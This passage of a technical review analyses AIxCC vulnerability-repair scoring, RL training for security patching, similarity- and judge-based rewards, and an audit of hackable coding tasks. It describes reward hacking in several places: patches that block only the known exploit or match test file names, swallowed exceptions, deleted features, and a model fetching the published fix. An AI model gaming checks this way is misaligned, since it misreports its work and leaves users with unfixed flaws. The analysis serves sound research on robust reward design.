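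The organisers applied the formula to each task separately, and Theori lost 7.2%. Team Atlanta, the winner, calculated a loss of nearly 10% by applying it to Theori's overall accuracy of 44.4%. Only 20 of Theori's 63 counted patches were accurate. Submitting freely was still a sound way to score points, because even if the other 43 patches caused the whole penalty, each took away less than 0.4 points, while each accurate patch added about 5.5 points before the penalty.

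The waste came from patches that had no chance of scoring. According to Zhang and colleagues, the errors came in bursts on one or two tasks, probably because the system generated patches in parallel without removing duplicates properly. A duplicate can't earn points, so even a small penalty on it only lowers the score. The prizes also depended on rank, so a difference of a few points was worth $1.5 million, whereas a training reward has no such jump.

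This rule would teach a model different things under different training methods. Xiaomi's grading method subtracts the group's mean from each reward and makes no further adjustment, so the average push towards submitting is proportional to the points gained. Under that method, a model in the position described above would learn to submit any patch with more than a 0.4% chance of being right, and the training would do almost nothing to teach it which of its patches were right.

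Dividing by the standard deviation, as *DeepSeekMath* does, changes the result. In a group of eight attempts that have each earned the 16 points, four might add the doubtful patch. If all four patches are wrong, those attempts score 15.97 and the others 16.00. Dividing by that tiny spread gives −1 to the attempts that submitted and +1 to the others, the same values that a much larger loss would produce. If one patch is right, its attempt gets +2.65 and the other seven get between −0.37 and −0.39. If the four patches succeed or fail independently, submitting does better on average only when each patch has a chance of about 25% or more of being right. The same scoring rule could therefore produce a reckless model without the division and a fairly cautious one with it.

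### Every patch against every team's PoVs

In the semifinal, a system could submit a patch only for a flaw it had found itself, so systems that were good at repair but poor at search had little chance to score. The organisers tested each patch by replaying the single PoV for that flaw, which is always a weak test.

For the final, DARPA changed both things. The organisers pooled the PoVs of all seven teams with their own and sorted them by the underlying flaw. After the deadline, they tested each patch against the pooled PoVs. To get credit for a flaw, a patch had to stop every PoV for that flaw.

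Patch B to the invented comment reader rejects only the known input. It would have passed in the semifinal if its author's PoV was that input, but failed in the final once another team submitted a file with different numbers. Patch C, which disables comments, would still have stopped every PoV.

Duplicate PoVs carried no accuracy penalty, so teams could submit several inputs for the same flaw, and the organisers could use all of them to check patches. Teams submitted 2,519 PoVs, of which about 200 scored. But the pool was less varied than its size suggests, because one system, Lacrosse, generated over 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed.

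Pooling is also limited because nobody wrote an exploit for a particular patch. The teams found their PoVs by attacking the original program, although daniel.haxx.se's *AIxCC curl details* (2025), by curl's maintainer, describes competitors trying to break each other's patches. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) notes that a PoV could still defeat a rival's patch and lower that team's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest future contests in which teams write exploits for specific patches.

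The test was also stronger for some flaws than for others. A planted flaw that several teams found had many PoVs, while a real flaw that only one team found might have just that team's PoV, because the organisers hadn't planted it and had none of their own.

Sorting PoVs by flaw is difficult as well. The proxy program shadowsocks-libev had five planted overflows in one function, each on a different line but otherwise the same. Several teams' systems treated them as one flaw, as Xiaomi's reward would. If the organisers group PoVs for two flaws together, a correct patch for either flaw fails, which is a false reject. If they split one flaw's PoVs into two groups, an incomplete patch may pass one of them.

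### Patches without a PoV

The final also let systems submit patches for flaws they hadn't managed to trigger. This makes sense because some flaws are easy to see in the code but hard to trigger with an input. The organisers tested patches against everyone's PoVs, so they could often verify such a patch even though the system that wrote it couldn't.

Three of the seven systems used this option. Their teams limited the number of such patches per task and held them back:

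- Theori's system waited at least 45 minutes and submitted only if its PoV-based patches had been succeeding.
- The system of the team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain waited until half the time had passed. It also asked a language model to judge the patch and fuzzed the patched program for 25 seconds.
- Lacrosse waited until 30 minutes before the deadline.

These delays substantially reduced a patch's score. A patch submitted at half-time is worth 4.5 points instead of 6, and one submitted 30 minutes before the end of a 12-hour task is worth about 3.1. If accuracy had been the only concern, the first such patch should have been submitted immediately. But waiting also meant that a PoV might turn up, and the system could then test the patch or drop it as a duplicate.

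Theori (2025) describes a design built around that possibility. Its system started writing a patch for a suspected flaw while still looking for an input to trigger the flaw. Once it had a PoV, the system ran it against the patch and restarted the repair if the patched program still crashed.

Deciding which suspected bugs deserved a patch was the hard part. Theori used several tools, including the static analyser Infer, and about 99.9% of Infer's warnings were false alarms. A language model scored how likely each report was to be a real bug, at about a tenth of a cent per report. An agent then examined at most the top fifth, at about 50 cents each.

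Team Atlanta's system could also write patches without PoVs, but the team decided after long debate not to submit any. The team credits Theori with three correct patches of this kind. Carney's slides list three patches without a PoV among the repairs of real flaws, and these may well be the same three.

Some systems also unintentionally fixed flaws they had never triggered. In shadowsocks-libev, three systems recognised that the same mistake recurred across the function and repaired several instances together. Two of those systems couldn't start a repair without a PoV. The semifinal rule, which tested a patch only against its own PoV, would have given no credit for the extra repairs.

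### Counting the results

DARPA first announced that the teams had found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). It later corrected the total to 63, so DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives 86% found and 68% patched. One sentence in it wrongly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the teams identified. The 43 patched flaws are 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 found.

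In the semifinal, the teams found 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15. The share of flaws they found rose from 37% to 86% in the final, while the share of found flaws that they also patched rose much less, from 68% to 80%. The average time to a patch fell from two hours to 45 minutes. Budgets grew, models improved and the tasks changed between the two rounds, so the figures don't isolate progress in the systems themselves.

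These totals count a flaw if any of the seven systems dealt with it. Team Atlanta, which did best, had 43 PoVs and 31 patches accepted, including some for real flaws. A single system is likely to get results closer to Team Atlanta's.

The teams also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of them, six in C and 12 in Java, along with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 distinct flaws in 10 projects, 12 of them patched. Many appear to have been modest in severity. Of the 15 in Java, 14 exhausted the program's memory or call stack, which can take a service down but doesn't normally give an attacker control.

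DARPA's most quoted figure is about $152 per task. Carney defines this as the cost per successful PoV, patch, report assessment or bundle, so it isn't the cost of repairing a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which at $152 each implies about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues' tables show only about 430 submissions that scored, so the larger count probably includes duplicate PoVs. Dividing the total by the 43 planted flaws that at least one team patched gives about $8,300 per flaw, although the total also paid for all the searching and for seven systems duplicating each other's work.

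### Ordinary agents on the same flaws

To learn how hard the 63 flaws were, Zhang and colleagues gave them all to two simpler agents: Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent for security patches. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The agents received a working PoV and the sanitizer's report for each flaw, so they did not have to find the flaws themselves. Each agent ran three times per flaw and succeeded if at least one run produced a valid patch.

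Claude Code patched 33 flaws for $120 in model costs, and MultiRetrieval patched 31 for $222. Each fixed about half of the flaws, and together they fixed 36. Most of these were standard mistakes, such as a missing bounds check, that the crash report pointed to. The competition systems patched 16 flaws that neither agent could, but missed nine that at least one agent patched.

The researchers first checked automatically that each patch built, stopped the PoV and passed the functional tests. Two reviewers then spent two person-weeks examining the passing patches by hand. They rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 passing patches and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57. The automatic checks alone would have put success at 84% for Claude Code and 90% for MultiRetrieval, but after manual review the rates were 52% and 49%. For MultiRetrieval, the automatic checks inflated success by a factor of 1.84, almost exactly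 the factor Shen and colleagues found when they replayed a single PoV on other flaws.

Some of the rejected patches capped the number of iterations of an endless loop without correcting the loop itself. Others blocked one route to the flaw but left another open. One patch to the image library libavif stopped the crash but produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures. A patch to the Linux service manager systemd removed the instruction that freed a block of memory, so the program leaked the memory instead of freeing it twice.

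Zhang and colleagues compare these error rates with the accuracy of the teams' patches, which was 84% for Team Atlanta and 79% for Trail of Bits, and conclude that the competition systems mostly did better. The comparison is loose because the teams' percentages come from the competition's scoring, which depends largely on PoVs and tests, while the agents' patches had to satisfy human reviewers. Shellphish, a team led by academics, had all 11 of its counted patches accepted. It fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting, but Zhang and colleagues warn that the particular flaws it patched may explain part of that record.

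### Why the ranking followed reliability

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, 79% more than Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute the ranking mainly to the systems' stability and accuracy. The organisers released the tasks in seven phases. Trail of Bits' system showed no activity after the third phase, and Theori's showed none after the fourth. Team Atlanta built most of its lead in the later phases. Many of the flaws in those phases were easy to find, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system reliably applying standard techniques would have placed in the top three.

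Small faults could have large effects. Team Atlanta had told its system not to patch any file with "fuzz" in its path, so that it wouldn't alter the programs used for testing. Hours before the deadline, the team noticed that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in their project names, so the rule would have stopped the system from patching anything. o2lab, the lab behind the Fuzzing Brain system, reports that a bug made the system overwrite successful PoVs with failed ones and submit the failed ones.

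The accuracy factor contributed to one team's low patch score. 42-b3yond-6ug came second on PoVs with 70 points but earned only 14 for patches, because of a bug in its patch submission system. One of its members, lkmidas (2025), recalls in *Two-year Recap* that the team wrote its code for removing duplicate patches very late, in response to the final rules on accuracy, and had little time to test it. The code tested each patch against the PoVs of other suspected flaws, and if two patches each stopped the other's PoVs, the system submitted only one.

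The final scores therefore measure a whole system's engineering at least as much as its skill in repair. Wireshark's 47 test programs, at about 455 megabytes each, were enough to fill some systems' disks. If a trainer used these scores as rewards, a model that wrote a good patch would get no reward whenever the software around it ran out of disk space.

### Which parts would carry over to training

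Pooling PoVs looks the most useful. Training already makes many attempts at the same task, so these can take the place of the rival teams, with every PoV from one attempt used to test all the patches in the group. The pool would be less varied than DARPA's, because attempts by one model tend to resemble each other, while the seven teams used different fuzzers and models. Adding PoVs from earlier versions of the model or from a fuzzer would make it more varied.

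The gate on patches, which Masud and colleagues also recommend, carries over to training as well. Copying DARPA's leniency towards patches that fail the functional tests needs more care. Systems could request the test result from the competition's server and try again without lowering their accuracy score. A model that can do this without limit over thousands of training episodes can tune its patches to tests that were meant to stay hidden.

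If finding and fixing are separate tasks and the trainer divides by the standard deviation, the 3-to-1 weighting of patches over PoVs has no effect, because the division cancels any factor applied to every reward in a group. When one episode covers both, the weighting works as DARPA intended, because an attempt that also repairs the flaw scores well above one that only triggers the crash.

Time decay suits a contest but not this kind of training. Suppose eight attempts all produce a correct patch in a 12-hour task, and four of them finish 24 minutes earlier. The faster four each score 0.1 points more. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, the faster four get +1 and the slower four get −1, even if the slower ones used the extra time to test their patches.

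A fixed penalty for wrong patches would be a simpler alternative to the accuracy factor. If a right patch earns a reward of 6, a wrong one incurs a penalty of c, and the trainer only subtracts the group's mean, submitting is worthwhile when the patch's probability of being right is above c/(6 + c). A penalty of 6 puts this threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 18 puts it at 75%. DARPA may have had good reason to be more lenient, because it wanted the teams to try new techniques.

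Report assessments would make a poor training reward in their original form. Eight of the 13 reports were valid, so a system that approved every report would have been right 62% of the time. The two best results were 10 and 9 correct assessments out of 13.

Other protections depended on people. DARPA banned what it called "Superman" defences, such as preventing a double release of memory by removing every instruction that releases memory. It also banned patches that hid a crash from the sanitizer, and it audited submissions after the round. Team Atlanta gives another example, a patch that wraps a Java program's entry point in code that catches every exception, which defeats a PoV without repairing anything. Xiaomi saw models drift towards swallowing exceptions during training. A team that risks losing a prize has a reason to obey a written rule, but a model in training needs a check that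 detects violations and removes the reward.

Scale is another obstacle to training. Building Wireshark took about eight minutes on a 128-core server. If each of the 25,000 attempts in one of Xiaomi's training steps needed one such build, the builds alone would take that server over 3,400 hours. The 63 planted flaws are also few compared with the 6,138 that Mei and colleagues reproduced from OSS-Fuzz. They would work better as a held-out test than as training data, at least for models that haven't seen the published solutions.

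Trained models played only a small part in the contest. Two teams fine-tuned open models, but only one used the result. Team Atlanta adapted a small Llama model to pick out the code its patching agents needed to read. Zhang and colleagues explain that fine-tuning was costly and uncertain, while prompting a leading commercial model gave more predictable results.

All seven systems are now public. AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* also includes the tasks, the competition software and the scoring program, which together are nearly a ready-made reward environment. As of March 2026, AIxCC's *Data Explorer* listed the data for a planned benchmark of language models as coming soon, because the organisers were still processing disclosures. CSAW's *Cyber Reasoning Challenge*, a similar contest for students, reuses Team Atlanta's evaluation software. The Fuzzing Brain team lists training datasets and stronger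 validation of patches among the next steps for the field. Neither the archive nor Zhang and colleagues' study describes a model trained on the released systems or tasks.

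## Training models to patch by replaying the exploit: the NIST and Grenoble experiments

The AI Cyber Challenge ranked finished systems and trained none of them. *Reinforcement Building*, a November 2026 study from NIST and the Université Grenoble Alpes in France, used replayed exploits to improve language models at security repair in two ways. RLVR changes the model's weights, while the other method keeps the weights fixed and rewrites the agent harness, meaning the instructions, tools, memory and limits around the model. Both methods used the same 153 vulnerabilities for practice.

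### Two ways to learn from the same flaws

The vulnerabilities come from ARVO, the collection of reproducible OSS-Fuzz flaws that Mei and colleagues rebuilt. The researchers took at most eight from each of 59 projects and excluded every project in their test benchmarks. Each task has a container with the vulnerable project, a command that builds it and a command that runs the PoV. The initial harness is a single agent with a shell and a page of instructions. The agent has 150 steps and 90 minutes of execution time, and it can't download the published fix, as Xiaomi's model learned to do.

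The experiments mainly used two of Google's open Gemma 4 models, one with 31 billion parameters (31B) and a much smaller one called E4B. For RLVR, the researchers trained low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the frozen weights. They used the group comparison from *DeepSeekMath* but dropped its penalty for drifting from a reference model.

The harness method also works in rounds. In each round, the model attempts 24 vulnerabilities twice. A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, then acts as the optimizer. It reads the full record of the 48 attempts, the oracle's output and the developers' fixes, and looks for mistakes that recur across vulnerabilities. It writes two alternative plans of up to six edits, such as a new tool or a rewritten instruction. A filter deletes any edit that names a file or function from the fixes.

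Each revised harness is then tested against the current one on 40 separate tasks, a test the researchers call the gate. The revision is kept only if it raises the success rate on those tasks and does so again on fresh runs. In the builds for the two Gemma models, the gate rejected 17 of 22 rounds.

### Which oracle graded which method

RLVR trained on the basic reward, which is 1 if the patched project builds and the PoV no longer sets off the sanitizer, and 0 otherwise. The harness builder used a stricter oracle with three further conditions:

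- Variants of the PoV that crash the vulnerable program must not crash the patched one.
- A run with LeakSanitizer, which detects memory that a program never releases, must stay clean.
- The project's seed corpus, a set of sample inputs for its fuzzer, must still run without error.

The variants would catch patch B for the invented comment reader, and the leak check could catch a patch like the faulty systemd patch in the AIxCC comparison. Patch C, which disables comments, would probably still pass, because a program that skips comments can read every seed file without an error.

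The two methods therefore differed in their oracle as well as in what they changed. If anything, this should have helped RLVR on the main test benchmark, because RLVR's training reward was also that benchmark's scoring rule. But nobody ran RLVR with the stricter oracle or built a harness with the basic one, so we can't tell from the study how much the extra checks contributed.

### Results on three benchmarks

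That main benchmark, *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), contains 200 published vulnerabilities from 29 C and C++ projects. It draws on public databases instead of OSS-Fuzz, so most flaws came without a ready-made PoV. Its agents could build, trigger and fix these 200 out of 898 candidates with usable reports, at $0.87 each. Producing a working PoV was the hardest step and succeeded 39% of the time. A patch passes if the project compiles and the sanitizer reports no error on the original PoV. The benchmark doesn't test whether the software still works.

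The researchers also used parts of two harder benchmarks. They took 41 tasks from *CyberGym-E2E*, which adds tests written by the projects' developers, and 53 from PatchBench, Shen and colleagues' set of flaws whose proper fix lies outside the functions in the crash report. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model and method | SEC-bench | CyberGym-E2E | PatchBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 31B, starting harness | 45.5 | 40.2 | 5.3 |
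| Gemma 31B, RLVR (384 episodes) | 57.5 | 53.7 | 17.0 |
| Gemma 31B, built harness | 77.7 | 70.7 | 18.5 |
| Gemma E4B, starting harness | 4.8 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma E4B, RLVR (3,584 episodes) | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Gemma E4B, built harness | 40.8 | 17.1 | 10.4 |

On SEC-bench, RLVR raised the larger model's success rate by 12 points, while the built harness raised it by 32. RLVR closed that gap with more training, reaching 77.7% after 1,408 episodes, but the harness had reached that rate after 190. On the small model, RLVR produced no improvement distinguishable from chance, while the built harness multiplied the success rate by more than eight.

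The ratio of 1,408 to 190 episodes, about 7.4, overstates the harness method's advantage because the researchers count only episodes whose records or rewards a method learns from. That excludes the gate, where the current harness and up to two candidates run on 40 tasks in each round. If both candidates reach the gate, a round adds at least 120 episodes, so the four rounds that produced the 31B harness could have added 480 to the 190. RLVR would then have used about twice as many episodes as the harness method, before counting the confirmation runs. The harness method still has a practical advantage because it needs no access to the weights. The optimizer's calls for the 31B build took 85 minutes and cost about $22, while RLVR needed about three hours of GPU training in every round.

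The comparison on PatchBench is more sobering. The built harness led RLVR by 1.5 points on the 31B model, less than one task out of 53, partly because the benchmark is strict. Shen and colleagues moved old flaws into newer versions of their projects and rewrote the surrounding code so the original patch no longer fits. They then ran a fuzzer that starts from the PoV and follows its path through the program. It found a median of 33 further crashing inputs per flaw, against 4 from ordinary fuzzing. A patch must stop all of these crashes, pass the project's tests, and produce the same output on harmless inputs as a hand-checked reference patch.

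The basic reward would score any patch that stops the replayed PoV as a success, but such patches often fail the fuller validation in a predictable way. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best agent that Shen and colleagues tested, produced 81 patches that stopped the PoV but failed this validation. In 41 of them, it had added a check near the reported crash but left other routes to the flaw open. Other agents' failures included deleting code, as when Buttercup, the AIxCC system from Trail of Bits, stopped an overflow in the network library nDPI by removing the whole block that extracts data from encrypted connections.

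A trainer could adopt much of this validation. The fuzzing takes about 20 minutes per task, and the trainer can reuse the inputs for every attempt. The reference patches take the most work. Shen and colleagues found that developers' security fixes don't always remove the root cause and often contain unrelated changes, so a person had to examine each one.

### Why the small model learned nothing

The small model succeeded in about 2% of its episodes on the training vulnerabilities at the start. At that rate, most groups contain only failures and so produce no update. Suppose a group has eight attempts, each with the same independent chance p of success. The chance that a group contains no success is:

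$$P(\text{no success})=(1-p)^8$$

For p = 0.02, the probability that all eight attempts in a group fail is 0.98⁸, or about 0.85, so the model learns nothing from around 85% of the groups. The group size of eight is an assumption for illustration, but the same formula gives quite different results for other starting values of p.

| Success rate per attempt | All eight fail | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|
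| 2%: E4B on the training tasks at the start | 85% | 15% |
| 15%: 31B on the training tasks at the start | 27% | 73% |
| 45%: E4B on the training tasks with its built harness | 1% | 99% |

The small model probably had less to learn from than the formula suggests, because vulnerabilities differ in difficulty. Suppose the model solves 5% of the tasks 40% of the time and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is still 2%, but now about 95% of groups contain no success. The 3,584 episodes would make 448 groups, and about 22 of those would produce an update. All 22 would come from the same eight or so vulnerabilities, so the model would mainly learn to repeat easy repairs it could already do.

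Bigger groups don't solve this. If every task had the same 2% chance of success on each attempt, only 27% of groups would contain no success with 64 attempts per task, as in *DeepSeekMath*. But each task would then need eight times as many runs, and the model would still have only two successes per hundred attempts to learn from.

A better remedy is to raise the success rate before reinforcement learning begins. Xiaomi did this by first training its 9-billion-parameter model to imitate worked examples. The NIST and Grenoble researchers applied RLVR directly, with the starting harness. Their results suggest building the harness first and then training the weights inside it. At a 45% success rate, almost every group of attempts would include both successes and failures. They didn't try combining the two, so their failed run shows that RLVR can't start from a near-zero success rate, but it doesn't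 show whether RLVR could have helped the small model later.

### Partial credit and how to game it

Another common way to handle a sparse reward is to give partial credit, also called reward shaping. A trainer could give 0.2 points for a patch that builds and 1 for a patch that also stops the PoV. A survey by Masud and colleagues describes several variants for ordinary program repair. RePair trains a critic, a second model that estimates an attempt's quality from past test results, and Repair-R1 adds points for writing tests and for following the output format. The survey recommends these extra rewards only to make the feedback denser or to stabilise training.

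The credit for building causes a problem in groups with no full success. If all eight patches in a group fail but four of them build, the rewards are 0.2 and 0, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The patches that build therefore get an advantage of +1, and the rest get −1. A credit of 0.01 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the credit's size. In about 85% of groups, the update would then teach the model only to write code that compiles.

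The easiest such patch only changes a comment. The vulnerable project already builds, so an edit that does nothing always earns the credit, while a serious repair attempt risks a compiler error. A model could learn to make harmless edits and attempt even fewer real repairs. If the trainer only subtracts the mean, as in Xiaomi's grading method, the advantages shrink to ±0.1 and a rare full success weighs more, but a harmless edit still scores higher than a repair that doesn't compile.

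Other intermediate goals have similar loopholes. A reward for moving the crash to a later point in the program favours patches that only relocate the error. A reward for the share of PoV variants that a patch stops is harder to game with a narrow check, but it still gives full reward for deleting the vulnerable feature. It also gives little reward to a model whose patches don't stop even the original PoV.

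*Reinforcement Building* also objects that designing partial credit requires anticipating how a particular model will fail, and the two Gemma models failed in quite different ways. The optimizer avoids this problem by reading the records of failed episodes. RLVR can't distinguish an attempt that scores 0 because the model tested an old build from one that scores 0 because the model misunderstood the bug. The optimizer can, and it can fix the first with a tool. Even when it saw no developers' fixes, the optimizer raised the small model's score on SEC-bench from 4.0% to 20.2% after four rounds, so most of what it needed was evidently in the records of the attempts.

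### Did the models lack knowledge or method?

With the starting harness, the 31B model ran out of steps or time before submitting a patch in 45% of its SEC-bench episodes, and in most of those it was repeating itself. It spent 63% of its actions reading files and only 8% building the project or running the PoV. On one flaw in mruby, it found the crashing function within a few steps, then printed the same few pieces of code 133 times in a row without editing a file.

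The built harness interrupts the model after three repeated commands and lets it restart with a note to itself. It also requires the model to write its current hypothesis as a comment before each command. The optimizer added that rule after finding that episodes with such comments ended in a fix 70% of the time and never looped, while the others ended in a fix 43% of the time and looped in 28% of cases. This was only a correlation, but the rule raised success by 32.5 points when tested at the gate. Unfinished episodes on SEC-bench fell to 0.5%, and the median episode shrank from 102 steps to 29. On the mruby flaw, the model now traced the bad pointer to its source, added a one-line guard and finished in 17 steps.

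At the matched budget, RLVR reduced unfinished episodes only to 35% and barely changed the mix of actions. RLVR doesn't single out the steps that mattered, so the model can learn to avoid loops only if enough of its passing attempts happen to avoid them.

The small model, by contrast, tended to give up early, after a median of 16 steps. It submitted a wrong patch in 60% of episodes and no patch in 32%. When working on a flaw in the media library GPAC, it edited the code but reran the PoV four times without rebuilding the project, so it kept testing the old program. The harness built for it has a tool called `fixcheck`, which rebuilds the project and replays the PoV in one step, and the harness doesn't let the model finish until the tool reports a fix. With this harness, the model ran the PoV on a fresh build 9.4 times per episode instead of 5.1. On the GPAC flaw, `fixcheck` showed that the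 first guard wasn't enough, and the model found a second place where the program used the same bad pointer.

RLVR also changed the small model's behavior but didn't improve its patches. The share of episodes with no patch fell from 32% to 22%, yet most of the additional patches didn't build.

A further experiment gives good evidence that the larger model could already fix many flaws. An AI agent directly edited the 31B model's weights. It located the state in which the model keeps rereading code and changed 64,512 of the 32.7 billion weights so that the next command would tend to be an edit. This raised the SEC-bench score from 45.5% to 59.8%, slightly above RLVR at the matched budget. Changing 0.0002% of the weights can hardly have added much security knowledge. The same approach raised the small model's score by only seven points, because most of its patches were wrong.

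For the small model, method and knowledge are harder to separate. *Reinforcement Building* describes the gain as better testing and revision, without new knowledge of the vulnerabilities. But its harness also contains notes on how to read each kind of sanitizer report and which repair usually fits. For a use-after-free error, the notes suggest comparing where the program released the memory with where it crashed, then clearing the stale pointer. The notes name no particular flaw, but they do teach general security knowledge, and removing them lowered the score by 17.8 points.

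The PatchBench scores also show that better method has limits. Even with its built harness, the 31B model failed more than 80% of tasks where the cause lay away from the crash. Loop guards and `fixcheck` help a model finish and test a repair, but they help less with finding a distant cause. A rule that lets the model stop once the PoV no longer triggers a crash may even encourage it to patch the symptom.

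A harness that suits one model can also hold another back. One built for Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered the score of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B by 12.2 points. GPT-OSS corrupted files when it made multi-line text substitutions, and a harness with a patching tool in the format it expected raised its score on SEC-bench from 59.5% to 91.8%. The AIxCC systems show the same effect as models improve. When Shen and colleagues ran Buttercup and Theori's RoboDuck with GPT-5.6 Sol, the two systems solved 42.7% and 29.6% of PatchBench, respectively. The same model solved 59.2% in Codex, a general-purpose harness. Team Atlanta's system also trailed the best general agents, partly because some of its fixed workflows made up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have.

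These findings concern open models well behind the frontier. Muse-Glimmer already solved 87.5% of SEC-bench with the starting harness, and the method didn't improve its score. The strongest agents have little room left to improve on the benchmark. The best agent patched 34% of the flaws when Lee and colleagues published SEC-bench in 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex now passes 97.3% of an expanded set. In all these results, a patch counts as successful if an oracle accepts it, and manual reviews regularly find wrong patches among the accepted ones.

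### Rewards that need no execution

Where the data include no PoV or working build, some researchers have trained models to repair flaws without running any code.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeCuRepair*, present the final version of the framework, mentioned earlier, that rewards closeness in meaning to the developers' patch. The model sees one vulnerable function and writes a repaired one. If the result doesn't parse, the reward is zero. Otherwise, it is the average of four similarities to the developers' version:

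$$R=\frac{\text{BLEU}+\text{Sim}_{\text{syntax}}+\text{Sim}_{\text{data}}+\text{Sim}_{\text{control}}}{4}$$

BLEU measures overlapping runs of words and symbols. The other terms compare the code's syntactic structure, how values pass between variables, and the order in which statements can run. The syntax term is the share of the developers' syntax tree pieces that also appear in the model's version.

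This reward is never sparse, because almost every attempt gets a slightly different score. Nearly every group therefore produces an update, even for a weak model. But the score measures resemblance to the developers' fix, so the flawed Patch B to the comment reader would score well, while a sound repair in a different function would score badly. *CyberGym-E2E* reports that many successful agent patches fix the same cause as the developers did but at a different location, and concludes that grading by similarity "would falsely reject most legitimate fixes". The syntax and data terms also measure only how much of the developers' version is present, so harmful additions don't lower them.

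Shen and colleagues use a closely related score, also built from BLEU, syntax and data flow, to detect patches that a model may have memorised. They treat a score above 0.75 as a warning, whereas very high similarity is the goal of SeCuRepair's training.

Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Big-Vul. That dataset's labels are unreliable, so some of the patches the model learned to imitate may not have been security fixes. Their main result is that the model's CodeBLEU, a standard similarity score, rose from 29.62 after imitation training to 36.13 after reinforcement learning. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 25.90. CodeBLEU overlaps heavily with the reward, so the increase mostly confirms that the model learned what the training rewarded.

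The human study is more informative. Four people with security experience rated 309 patches from 1 to 5 by comparing them with the developers' versions. The paper calls 58% of SeCuRepair's patches "workable drafts", against 50% for GPT-4o, but this includes patches that scored 3, which are incomplete or contain superfluous logic. SeCuRepair had only 55 patches that scored 4 or 5 (18% of the 309) and GPT-4o had 50, so reinforcement learning on similarity mainly produced more partial fixes.

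A second approach adds a model as judge. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Vul-R2*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with this reward for a patch o:

$$R(o)=\begin{cases}-2 & \text{if the critic rejects the patch}\\ 1+\text{Sim}(o,\text{developers' patch}) & \text{if the critic accepts it}\end{cases}$$

Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and the model gains or loses another point for its output format. The critic is an ordinary chat model with a prompt, though Masud and colleagues class it as a learned verifier. It is the same Qwen model that Wen and colleagues started their training from, so it may well miss the flaws that the trained model can't recognise in its own patches.

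The critic's verdict also dominates the reward, since a wrong verdict shifts the score by at least 3 points and similarity can shift it by at most 1. If the critic mistakenly accepts patch B, the patch earns nearly as much as the correct one. If it rejects a sound but unusual repair, the repair gets −2, the same as a nonsense patch. Yang and colleagues decided against a judge for this reason, citing evidence that language models often can't tell a vulnerable function from its patched version. Trainers have less choice about using a judge when the code is newly written.

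Wen and colleagues count a generated patch as successful only if it matches the developers' patch exactly. With ten candidates per flaw, Vul-R2 matched 108 of 435 patches (24.8%) on the PrimeVul dataset. Most of that came from earlier training on written reasoning, which reached 22.3% by itself. Without the critic, Vul-R2 matched seven fewer patches on PrimeVul and one fewer on a second dataset, so the critic added little even by the paper's own measure.

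Exact match counts a correct patch as a failure if it differs in any detail from the reference patch, and it favours models trained on code from the same project. When Yang and colleagues put all of a project's functions in either the training data or the test data, the exact-match scores of three earlier systems fell by about 90%, and every model scored below 5%. PrimeVul splits its data by date and doesn't separate projects, so some of Vul-R2's score may come from training on code from the projects it was tested on.

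Rewards of this kind could in principle cover flaws that cause no crash, but there is little evidence so far that they do. After reinforcement learning, SeCuRepair's similarity score doubled for SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query, but the test set contained only two examples. It had none for missing permission checks, and Vul-R2 matched none of its four injection flaws. Both projects and the NIST and Grenoble study used only C and C++ code, and the study's vulnerabilities were all memory errors or other faults that a sanitizer can report.

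## Patches that pass the checks and are still wrong: an audit of training tasks and P2Patch

Manual reviewers keep finding wrong patches that an oracle has accepted. How much this matters for training depends on how many wrong patches ordinary training tasks accept. Rajan measured this for general coding tasks in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), first in June 2026 and then with stricter checks in later versions up to November.

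### Tasks that accept a wrong patch

Rajan compares each patch with the reference patch, the fix that the task treats as correct. A task is hackable if its tests accept at least one patch that makes the program behave differently than it does with the reference patch.

The audit covers 49 tasks from the Python projects Astropy and Django, taken from SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened selection of SWE-bench tasks. Rajan asked a language model to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem, then ran the tests on them. For each patch that passed and wasn't a copy of the reference patch, another model wrote a probe, a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. If any result differed from the reference patch's, Rajan counted the task as hackable.

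When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the wrong patches, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) were hackable. With the newer Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%, so the rate depends on the model writing the patches as well as on the tests. Both models saw the first 30 lines of the reference patch, which a model in training would not see. Without those lines, Sonnet 5.5 hacked 32.0% of the tasks.

A patch that behaves differently isn't always wrong, because several behaviours may be acceptable. Counting only differences on inputs that the task description mentions lowers the rates to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. But some of the patches are plainly wrong. One Django patch applied its security settings for encrypted connections only when the file names matched those in the test, much as patch B to the comment reader rejects only the known input.

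The June version had reported a rate of 28.6%, or 14 tasks. In three of those tasks, the model had reproduced the correct fix, but its patches were counted as wrong. Rajan noticed this only after comparing the patches with the reference.

### Wrong patches in released training data

Those patches came from a model that was trying to cheat. To see what happens when models try to solve tasks honestly, Rajan examined 5,016 agent attempts that the SWE-smith project had released. The project's researchers had kept these attempts because their patches passed the tests, then used them to train the open model SWE-agent-LM-32B by imitation. The tests therefore acted as a reward, even though the training wasn't reinforcement learning.

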